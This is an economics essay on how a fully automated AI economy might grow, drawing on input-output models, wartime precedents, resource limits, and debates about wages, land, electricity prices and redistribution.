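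Field and Ilzetzki may both be right, because a production line can get better at making one aircraft while manufacturing as a whole loses time to changeovers and missing materials. Field's figures for the war years are less reliable than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, because by 1944 munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing output and had no real market price. AI developers could gain from the kind of learning Ilzetzki describes if they built the same design of data centre or power plant hundreds of times. They would gain less if each new generation of chips required a different building and cooling system.

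### What a private build-out would lack

In 1940, 14.6% of the American labour force was unemployed, or 9.5% if people on government relief work count as employed. By 1944 the rate was 1.2%, and the number of people at work, including soldiers, had risen by about 36%. Women, teenagers and retired people also took jobs, so employment could keep growing after unemployment had almost disappeared. In 2026 a fall in unemployment to 1.2% would raise employment by only about 3%, so an AI build-out on a wartime scale would soon run out of unemployed people to hire unless machines could do the work.

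The public also put up with a lot because it wanted to win the war. Higgs thinks national solidarity kept many people from getting angry about shortages, although that solidarity faded after the first months and did not prevent a large black market. AI companies can't count on similar patience when most Americans already oppose a data centre near their homes. A government that saw AI as a contest with a rival country might ask for sacrifices. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president put some orders ahead of others.

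Wartime officials stopped car production but tried to make sure that everybody could buy food. AI developers bidding for land, power and builders would have no reason to protect necessities. Without similar intervention, higher prices would force the people with the least money to cut back first.

However, a private build-out would probably never get as large as the war effort. The big AI investors' spending is approaching 3% of American GDP, about the military's share in 1940. To raise the military's share to 43%, the government taxed tens of millions of people for the first time and borrowed $167 billion. AI companies can't tax anyone, so they would need either enormous revenue or investors willing to lend on a wartime scale.

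## A fully automated economy in an input-output model

An economy in which machines did all the work could expand without taxes or outside investors by turning its own output into more factories, power plants and robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this could happen, assuming that AI and robots can do every job but that each industry otherwise keeps its present methods. American industry could then double its output every 14 months if it reinvested everything, or about every 26 months if people consumed part of it. This growth would consist mostly of steel, concrete and machinery, so unlike better software, which can run on existing chips, it would compete directly with housebuilders and carmakers.

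### How an economy copies itself

An input-output table records what each industry in an economy buys from every other industry, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. It does for the whole economy what manufacturers' lists of materials did for the wartime Controlled Materials Plan. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

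A simple model economy has only two goods, steel and machines. One machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year out of 10 tonnes of steel. If the economy has 100 machines and puts half of them in mills, they make 500 tonnes, which is exactly what the other 50 need to build 50 more. The stock of machines therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. If new machines start work straight away, the stock doubles in about 17 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate drops to 0.4 and doubling takes 21 months.

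No other split does better. With 80 machines in mills and 20 in workshops, most of the steel would pile up unused and the economy would gain only 20 machines a year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth for any number of goods. At the Von Neumann growth rate, all output goes back into production and every industry grows at the same pace:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

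Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the materials that each dollar of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment that must be in place. Only one growth rate, g, gives every industry a positive output. Binder solves the equation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, and adds two new industries that make robots and sell computing.

### From a doubling in 10 months to one in 26

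Binder starts by treating labour as free, then adds one complication at a time. The rates in the table are based on the assumption that plants run day and night, as they might in a war, with pauses for maintenance. They compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
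| Robots and computing replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fuels and metals become harder to extract | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to complete | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of replacing workers barely slows growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The robot also needs an AI to control it. Binder relies on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power, which implies that a $425,000 server can run enough AI to replace about 130 workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the same server would replace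 only 1.3 workers and, at $70,000 a year per worker, would take almost five years to pay for itself.

To allow for depletion, Binder doubles the equipment that mines and fuel producers need for each unit of output. Binder also allows for delays, with an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction.

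The consumption step rearranges the equation that links interest rates to growth as g = (r − ρ)/θ, where r is now the Von Neumann rate. Binder's results fit a discount rate, ρ, of 10% and a θ of 1.5. With those values, a Von Neumann rate of 0.59 gives a growth rate of about 0.33, and the published rates at other levels of plant use also match to within rounding. A discount rate of 10% is high, but it would suit people who saw a serious danger that the boom would end in catastrophe. At 1%, people would save more and output would double in about 21 months.

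The results depend more on how many hours factories run than on which country they are in. At today's working hours, the final growth rate is 0.23, which means doubling in three years. Binder also ran a coarser version with free labour for 18 rich countries. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data have problems, the average rate was 0.54, and Germany had the lowest at 0.39.

Binder's doubling time of about a year is similar to a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who also assumed full automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead starts from a single robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and earns its owner at least five times that. The robot pays for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots could double within months even if owners invested only their profits. But that return is based on today's wages. As robots multiplied,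 wages would fall, and motors and steel would cost more. The input-output model gives slower growth because mills and power plants have to expand along with the robots.

Growth could also be faster. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries change their methods without inventing anything new. They stop building offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older techniques. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage when the workers are cheap robots. With these changes, the Von Neumann rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy doubles every four to eight months.

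### What the machines would buy

An economy growing at the maximum rate would look very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of American output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
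| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would shift as the economy changed. Still, robots and data centres together account for less than 2% of output. The AI build-out of 2026 competes mainly for chips and electricity, but an industrial build-out would compete far more for builders and machine tools.

Even if total output didn't grow, construction would have to become four times as large and machinery about sixteen times as large. American aircraft output rose 28-fold between 1939 and 1943, so an industry can grow that much in a few years. But the government paid for most wartime factories and banned the production of civilian cars to free up other factories. Private investors would have to outbid other buyers for the same resources.

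### Which prices would rise, and for how long

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing while the boom lasted.

An investor who wanted a robot to pay for itself within a year could offer $260,000 for one that cost $30,000 to make, at least until robots became common enough to push wages down. A humanoid robot needs much the same parts as a car, so carmakers would be competing for motors, copper and electronics with buyers who could pay several times as much.

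Machinery and metals would probably be the first to become cheaper again. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates the shift from today's economy, using 71 broader industries. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Construction takes somewhat longer, and electricity takes longest because the industry is already large and power plants are expensive. Electricity output takes 2.4 years to double if new plants start work immediately, and about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling takes about half as long. The number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million in about four years.

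Building work and electricity would thus stay expensive longest. Suppose demand for building work doubles at the old price, with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.3. The price rises to about 2.4 times its old level. If housebuilders respond to prices as other buyers do, they get 23% less building work than before. This single-market disruption would mostly hurt people waiting for a home.

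The shortages could last longer than the model implies, because its building times leave out permits and queues, which can currently add years to a power plant or a mine. In Part 3, Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits, and counts how long a turbine takes to make but not how long a buyer waits in the queue. Leaving out queues makes sense once the economy has enough turbine factories, but prices rise most while buyers are queuing. The model is therefore a better guide to growth after the shortages than to the shortages themselves.

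### How much people would have to give up

Without borrowing from abroad, a country can invest only what it doesn't consume. Suppose output is 100, of which people consume 80 and firms invest 20. If investment doubles to 40 in a year while output grows by 5%, consumption has to fall by 19%, from 80 to 65. Investment can grow by a larger percentage than output without reducing consumption, but only if output rises by at least as many units as investment. In this example, output would have to grow by 20% to keep consumption at 80. That would be difficult at the start of a build-out, when firms are paying for factories that don't yet produce anything.

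The savings formula behind the 0.32 figure would justify an even larger cut in consumption. With ρ at 10% and θ at 1.5, people consume only about 45% of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment, compared with roughly 90% in the US today. If the share changed overnight, consumption would halve, and at a growth rate of 0.32 it would take just over two years to recover. This would easily count as severe disruption, but a planner using the formula would choose it because later consumption would be much higher.

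Fast growth doesn't require such a sacrifice, however. In Part 2, Binder holds consumption of every good at or above its present level, and electricity output still doubles in about four years. To see why, suppose that 80 of the 100 machines in the invented economy make clothes and the other 20 work in mills and workshops. Moving 40 machines from clothing to mills and workshops would triple the production of machines but halve the supply of clothes. If the clothing machines stay where they are and every new machine goes to a mill or workshop, that part of the economy grows at 0.5 a year and triples in 2.2 years, without reducing the supply of clothes.

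In a simpler version of Binder's model, too, a far smaller initial investment delays the doubling of output by only a few years. If investors put 13% of American GDP into autonomous factories, roughly what the country now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The delay is short because most of the growth comes from the factories' own reinvested output.

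The full simulation also suggests that extremely high saving rates gain little time. The results below assume an average building delay of half a year, and investment never cuts consumption below today's level.

| Maximum share of output invested | Years until electricity output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Saving more than about 70% makes no difference because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Demolishing existing buildings for their parts would gain at most a few months, because most buildings are in use and houses contain little that factories need.

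In a market, though, nobody guarantees that consumption stays at today's level. Investors could outbid households, and rivalry would give them a reason to invest quickly. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose factories can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one country reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Even Binder's guarantee wouldn't protect everyone. National accounts count a new house as investment, so builders could switch from building houses to building factories without reducing measured consumption.

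In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, AI and other equipment to give a typical person the most valuable consumption over time. Spending on chips and research increases the amount of work AI can do, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The model adds costs for expanding equipment quickly, so the planner spreads investment over more years, which softens any early cut in consumption. Users can also make the planner uncertain about how much work AI will be able to do, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment further.

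In GATE's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. Because the world invests about a quarter of its output, growth of 23% would allow investment to almost double in a year without reducing consumption, while growth of 3% would allow it to rise by only 12%. A build-out is therefore most likely to reduce consumption if investors expect explosive growth and spend accordingly before it arrives. GATE can't show how unevenly people would share such a loss, because it models only an average person.

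### Metals, oil and solar power

Most metals would slow growth very little. Mines supply only about 4% of what goes into investment, and steel, the main metal in a fast-growing economy, comes from abundant ore. Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne would need in a larger economy, assuming technology does not improve.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
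|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | No change | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Dysprosium (used in strong magnets) | 1.7 times | 4 times | 7 times |

Copper is the most important constraint among the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to use poorer ore, with about 0.15% copper in an economy ten times as large, compared with about 0.5% today. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable that carries the same current has a cross-section about 60% larger but weighs half as much.

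Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about half of the 3,100 billion barrels it can recover with current technology. Binder estimates that doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take more oil than is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

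Solar panels avoid this limit because factories can keep making more of them. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) argues that only a manufactured energy source can fuel growth in the long run, provided it yields enough energy relative to the energy used to make it. But relying on solar panels would slow growth at first. Before accounting for construction delays and consumption, the economy in Binder's model grows at a rate of 0.79 a year on fossil fuels at present extraction costs, 0.50 on nuclear power, and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of batteries.

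The main estimate of 0.59 allows only for a doubling of costs in mining and fuels, so an economy that ran on solar power and batteries would grow more slowly. With the same savings formula, 0.45 falls to 0.23, which means the economy would take three years to double even without building delays. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that four hours of batteries would not be enough for a reliable power supply.

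### Whether expensive materials would stop the growth

Another reader argued that demand for energy and raw materials would cause inflation throughout the economy. Interest rates might also rise so far that people who had lost their jobs to automation couldn't refinance their debts.

High prices alone would not end the growth. When machine makers pay more for steel, steelmakers can spend the extra money on new mills. Growth slows if that spending doesn't increase steel output, which is likely in the first few years and less likely once robots can build mills and mines. The argument that high prices do harm is much stronger for households. An investor who can earn 59% a year from factories has no reason to lend to a home buyer for less, and a family that owns no steel shares gains nothing from higher steel prices.

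The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a more basic problem, that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Binder's figures for oil support this. But growing 30-fold, or about five doublings, would take almost six years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year and more than ten at 0.32. These limits would come long after the shortages of the first years, and technology would probably have changed by then.

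Chips may be a more immediate limit. Some readers thought chip factories would be the hardest thing to double each year because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. However, Binder had not studied chips in detail and conceded that the data might obscure the problem by grouping them into a larger industry. The model does have this weakness. It assigns each detailed industry the average equipment needs of a broader group, so it treats a chip factory, which needs unusually expensive machinery, as ordinary electronics manufacturing. The memory shortage also suggests that a product can limit production of many others even if it accounts for little of total output.

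### Whether a few slow tasks would hold back the rest

Full automation is the assumption that matters most. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to accelerate growth only very gradually, because "weak links" limit production. Robots that could wire a thousand houses a day would not finish any more houses if every house still needed a human plumber and plumbers were scarce.

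How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put well below 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and machines can do unlimited amounts of some tasks. Output can then at most double if the tasks people still do account for half of all costs, or grow up to 20-fold if they account for a twentieth.

Binder replies that workers could also change jobs. If people had to do only one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, and Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But this works only if people can move easily between tasks. A laid-off driver can't start repairing chip-making machines the next month, so the wages of people with scarce skills would rise steeply in the meantime.

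Physical work may take much longer to automate than cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI takes over all cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92. The example assumes that physical automation takes about 100 million times the starting AI computing capacity, and that the world's capacity grows by only 22% a year. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, AI would take over cognitive work in about two years and physical work in about 15. For the 13 years in between, the need for human labor would still limit how fast anyone could build factories.

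*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect the weak links to disappear. In its model, people and machines may depend on each other at any given level of automation. But producing more generates more data, which lets machines take over more tasks, so the economy becomes fully automated in finite time. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's account of the past. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth drops sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly machines will learn the remaining tasks, and there is little evidence yet on physical work.

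### How slowly organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. Electricity is a good precedent. According to McKinsey, it brought large productivity gains only once manufacturers had redesigned their factories around electric motors, which had long been available.

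Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the growth by a few years but not prevent it. An AI that could do any job would need less reorganisation than electricity did, because a firm could give it work much as it would a skilled new employee. Strict regulation in one country would move the factories to another, and competitors would find it hard to stay out. This argument is plausible for a new company with an empty site, but less so for a hospital or a power grid, where rules and old equipment limit what even a very capable worker can change. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

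A delay of a few years has little effect on the economy's eventual size. But a power plant takes about that long to build, so slow adoption could spare households some of the worst shortages if suppliers used the time to expand.

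## Whether machine workers would outbid people for land, energy and food

An automated economy could double its output about every two years and still leave many people poorer. If machines did every job more cheaply than people, wages would fall towards the cost of the machines, and as the machines multiplied they would need more of the land and energy that people use. Economists who have modelled this mostly agree that wages would shrink to a tiny share of total income, but they disagree about whether a day's pay would buy less than it does now.

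### Wages that follow the price of machines

The economist Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, described in 2001 how wages could collapse while output soared. The model treats people and intelligent machines as interchangeable workers:

Y = A · (H + U)^α · K^β · M^γ

In this model, output depends on the level of technology, human workers, intelligent machines, ordinary computers and all other capital. While computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough to pay for themselves, investors keep building them as long as the going wage is more than a machine must earn to cover its cost. The added machines bring the wage down to that level.

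A machine must earn enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as new machines get cheaper. At an interest rate of 20%, a $10,000 machine whose price halves every two years must earn about $5,500 a year, and a person doing the same job can't earn more. If interest rates stay constant, wages also halve every two years. A worker on $70,000 would earn less than $10,000 within six years, even though output in Hanson's main example grows by 45% a year.

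In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $425,000 server replaces 130 office workers. Over four years, the server costs about $820 a year for each worker replaced, and electricity at 10 cents per kWh adds about $80, so an office worker might have to accept $900 a year to compete. A manual job also needs a share of a $30,000 robot, which brings the total to about $3,000 a year. But if office work took 100 times as much compute, which is also plausible, the machine would cost $90,000 a year for each worker replaced, and most office workers would still be cheaper.

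Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that AI can do any job given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Machines eventually do at least part of all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. A worker is then worth the compute that hiring a person saves:

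wage = compute needed to do the job × what a unit of compute could produce elsewhere

If doing a job for an hour takes compute that could otherwise produce $20 of goods, no employer will pay a person more than $20 an hour. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute eventually settles at a level above zero, so wages stop falling, and total wages never drop below what they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could form a community without AI and produce what they used to, which would be more than they were adding to the AI economy. In a competitive economy, any change that raised output would already have happened.

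This guarantee applies only to the total. If AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers specialises in, and compute is plentiful, their pay drops at once. Others may earn more for a while because AI can't yet do their jobs.

The two models differ on total wages because Restrepo treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. In Hanson's model, machines become cheaper and more plentiful relative to the other capital they work with, and doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. As a result, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before.

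### How scarce land changes the result

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz assume that machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, and they trace the fall in wages to inputs that nobody can make more of. While the number of factories is fixed, another machine worker lowers everyone's pay, and factory owners gain exactly what existing workers lose. Wages can recover once investors build more factories. But the supply of land stays fixed, so as workers and factories multiply, each has less land, and landowners gain at the expense of wages. Workers whose pay still buys as many manufactured goods can be worse off if their rent rises.

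Korinek has extended the argument to AI systems that earn and spend money for themselves. They would buy energy, silicon and aluminium much as people buy food and housing. At first they would mostly compete for things households have little use for, such as silicon, and people would gain from trading with them. Later they would make land and energy too expensive for people living on wages, who might decide they couldn't afford the space to raise children. The bidding doesn't require AI systems to have their own money. A company that owned the AI systems might bid just as much, but its profits would go to shareholders.

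Scarce land also weakens the argument about a community without AI, as Restrepo acknowledges. For example, a community that produces $100 of goods and pays $10 in rent has $90 left, but it would have only $50 left if AI firms bid the rent up fivefold. A community that owns its land is no worse off, and can lease it out for $50 if it prefers. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is true in the model, but tenants get none of the income from land.

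Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of such a fall at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument uses a production function with land, W:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

The exponents add up to 1, and L includes people and machines. If labour and capital each grow n-fold on the same land, wages are multiplied by n^(−c), where c is the share of output that pays for land (or for land and other natural resources, if W includes them). Trammell, an economist at Stanford, points out that this share is currently small, so the effect looks weak. At a share of 5%, ten times as much labour and capital would lower wages by only 11%.

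But this formula assumes that firms can replace land easily enough for its share of output to stay constant. The table compares that case with one in which the share starts at 5% but the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is only 0.5. Technology doesn't improve in either case.

| Growth in labour and capital | Fall in wages, land's share constant | Fall in wages, land hard to replace |
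|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 52% |
| 100 times | 21% | 97% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | Over 99.9% |

Better technology could offset much of this. Doubling productivity would more than make up for any of the falls in the middle column. Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for some time, perhaps many years after AGI, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a strong argument about the very distant future, but it has little bearing on the next 20 years. For that period, Barnett relies on the possibility that machine workers will multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need.

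Automation could also draw equipment away from human workers. In one of Trammell's examples, firms divide their capital between workplaces with people and fully automated ones. When the automated ones become more productive, firms move capital into them until it earns the same return in both. If capital earns a third of the income in the human workplaces, a fourfold rise in the productivity of the automated ones halves wages, even with no shortage of land. Wages rise if the tools people use improve just as fast. A survey by Trammell and Korinek finds that wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, returns to scale and which technologies improve.

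In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence forever, because the population would shrink until workers became scarce and wages rose again. Barnett points out that this floor disappears when machines can do the work. Employers can then pay for a machine's electricity instead of paying a person enough to live on.

### What AI firms could pay for electricity

The server installation in Binder's model draws 12 kilowatts, or about 105,000 kWh a year. It costs $425,000, or about $106,000 a year over four years. At $1 per kWh, electricity adds another $105,000 a year, so the owner breaks even if the server earns about $211,000 a year. A household that used 10,000 kWh a year would pay $10,000 at that price, compared with less than $2,000 today. The extra $8,000 or so is 13% of the budget for a household that spends $60,000 a year, and about a third for one that spends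 $25,000.

At current rental prices, the server earns only about $140,000 a year. A prospective buyer could therefore pay at most 32 cents per kWh for electricity, even with no other running costs. But an owner who has already bought the server will keep running it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, so at the same rent they could pay up to $1.33. If AI became good enough for the server to replace 130 workers on $70,000 each, and the owner could charge what those workers used to earn, the owner could pay more than $80. Competition between servers would eventually bring those earnings down, but perhaps not for the first few months.

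*The 100x Problem*, a blog post on AI and the power grid, estimates that factories such as steel mills cut back when power costs 5 to 10 cents per kWh, and that even the least valuable AI work is still worth running at three to six times the price that shuts a steel mill. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a power shortage would close factories well before data centres.

A price of $1 per kWh would last only until firms had built enough new power plants. In the United States, power from new solar farms with batteries or new nuclear reactors costs very roughly 5 to 20 cents per kWh before delivery. If anyone can build more at 20 cents, the long-run price can't stay far above that, however much AI firms would pay. The household would then pay about $2,000 plus delivery. But several years at $1 would still cause severe disruption, and in Binder's simulation electricity output takes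 about four years to double.

The cap also rises with interest rates, because most of the cost of solar and nuclear power comes from building the plant. If a plant costs $1 for every kWh it delivers in a year and lasts 30 years, its owner needs about 6.5 cents per kWh to earn 5% a year, but 30 cents to earn 30%. In an economy where robot factories returned 30%, nobody would build power plants that returned less. Electricity could therefore stay expensive throughout a boom even with no shortage of sites or equipment.

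### Why land has no such cap

Firms can't lower the price of land by producing more of it, so its price depends on what the highest bidder can earn from it. A hectare of American solar farm produces very roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, which by Binder's figures would run about 1,200 machine office workers. A hectare of wheat provides enough calories for about a dozen people. At 3 cents per kWh, the solar farm brings in $30,000 a year, while the wheat sells for around $700. Most of the $30,000 has to pay for the panels, but if a developer offered the landowner a tenth of it, that would exceed the value of the whole harvest.

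For now there is enough land for both people and machine workers. Solar farms covering about 4.3 million hectares could produce all the electricity the United States uses. That is less than 3% of the area of its cropland, and many of the farms could be built in deserts. Ten times as much electricity would require an area equal to more than a quarter of the cropland, and a hundred times as much would require nearly half the country. If electricity use doubled every 26 months, as output does in Binder's model with consumption, it would reach those levels in about 7 and 14 years. More efficient panels and chips would delay the conflict over land, and nuclear power needs far less land than solar.

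Land in cities could become expensive much earlier, mostly because of demand from rich people. Data centres and robot factories don't need to be near a city centre, but their owners may want to live there. Korinek and Stiglitz expect these owners to take the best locations, leaving workers with cheaper housing and longer commutes.

### Whether people would keep well-paid jobs

People could keep good jobs even if AI did everything better, as long as AI had more valuable things to do. Suppose that in one hour a server can do either $1,000 worth of drug research or bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. Using the server for bookkeeping means giving up $1,000 of research, so its owner gains by hiring a bookkeeper for less than $100 an hour. Economists call this comparative advantage. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that it could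 preserve good jobs if AI faced limits that people didn't, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage, as both Barnett and *On comparative advantage and AGI* point out. If servers multiplied until another hour of research was worth only $10, nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than $1 an hour. The bookkeeper would still have a job, but it wouldn't pay enough to live on. Horses are the usual precedent. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had become able to do nearly all of their work. The comparison applies to wages but not to everything else, because people, unlike horses, can own land and vote.

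Compute might not stay scarce for long. If eight chips could do the work of 130 people, as in Binder's model, the 20 million chips now in AI data centres could replace about 325 million workers. The 200 million that Epoch AI projects for the end of 2028 could replace more than 3 billion, roughly the number of people who work worldwide. AI can't yet do all of those jobs. If each job took 100 times as much compute as Binder's model assumes, the 2028 chips could replace only about 33 million workers, and comparative advantage could protect wages for many years. It could hardly protect them at all if Binder's figure is right.

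People may also want some services only from other people. In Hanson's model, wages keep rising with output if human-only jobs keep a constant share of output. A 5% share would slow growth, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. Restrepo is more doubtful that wages would rise with output, because an AI therapist that was always available and knew its patient perfectly might win over even people who say they want a human. Such jobs might remain, but the cost of using AI to do them would limit their pay.

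### Who owns the land and the machines

People could live well without wages if they owned enough of the automated economy. In Hanson's model, people's income rises quickly if they keep a fixed share of all capital, including the machines. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan about a discussion with Hanson, therefore predicts that people will live far above subsistence even if wages fall to that level. This is plausible for the average person, but the average depends mostly on people who already own a lot.

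According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own about two-thirds of the country's wealth and nearly nine-tenths of its shares. The poorer half own about 2.5% of the wealth and 1% of the shares. In a hypothetical economy with similar ownership, the poorer half earn a quarter of all wages, and automation cuts total wages from 60 to 20. The last two columns of the table show the poorer half's total income if they receive 2.5% or 1% of the income from capital and land.

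| Output | Wages | Income from capital and land | Poorer half's income at 2.5% | Poorer half's income at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before automation) | 60 | 40 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 29.5 | 14.8 |

When output has doubled, the poorer half have lost 41% of their income if their share is 2.5%, and 56% if it is 1%. By the time output has grown tenfold, they are much richer than at the start with the 2.5% share, but still slightly poorer with the 1% share. The danger is therefore greatest early on, if wages fall before returns on small savings have grown. Even later, people with no assets gain nothing, and many in the poorer half have more debts than assets.

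Owning a home also shields a family from rising rents, even if the family owns no shares. About two-thirds of American households own their homes, and the rest lack this protection. Homeowners would still face higher property taxes if land values rose, and their children would have to rent or buy at the new prices.

Landowners might also sell too early. Korinek thinks people may be less patient than AI systems and may accept a good price for land they will later need. A seller who invested the money in robot factories could do very well, but one who spent it would be as exposed to rising rents as any other tenant. Korinek suggests limiting people's right to sell land to AI systems and giving everyone a permanent right to some energy, or an income that rises with land and energy prices.

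### Cheap goods and expensive necessities

Automation would make many goods much cheaper, so a large pay cut wouldn't necessarily make people poorer. Suppose a family's income halves. It used to spend 60% of its budget on things that are now 90% cheaper, such as clothes, furniture and software, and the rest on housing, food and energy. The family can afford 9% more than before if housing, food and energy still cost the same, but 42% less if they double in price.

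Food might not become much more expensive in rich countries. If land rent made up 3% of the price of supermarket food, with most of the rest covering processing, transport and shops, a tenfold rise in rent would raise the price by 27%. Automation could cut the other costs by at least as much. But for a family that buys plain grain, rent might be 25% of the price, and the same rise would more than triple what they pay. Poor families in poor countries could go hungry even while supermarket food in rich countries was getting cheaper. The food crisis of 2007 and 2008 similarly hurt poor buyers while the world economy was growing.

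Cheap goods also can't replace housing. A family that saves $5,000 a year on clothes and furniture can spend the money on rent, but other tenants have saved the same amount and want the same flats. Where builders can't add more homes, landlords can raise rents and take much of the saving.

### Taxes, and governments that no longer need workers

The transfers needed to protect people would be small compared with an automated economy's output. In the invented economy, once output has doubled, 3% to 4% of it would restore the poorer half's old income. American governments already collect about a quarter of the country's output in taxes. But much of that comes from wages, which fall from 60% of total income to 10% in the example, so governments would have to tax capital and land instead.

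Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments could tax landowners' windfall gains without reducing output, because a tax doesn't change the amount of land. In principle, everyone could then gain from automation. Taxing capital is harder, since a tax on new factories discourages investors from building them or pushes them to build in another country. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider shorter patents, which would let buyers benefit from an invention sooner but might slow innovation. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns.

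Trammell thinks that full automation could lead to less inequality. Governments now avoid taxing productive people too heavily because those people might work less, whereas a robot works just as much whatever the tax rate. But this removes only one argument against redistribution, and it gives robot owners no reason to agree to it.

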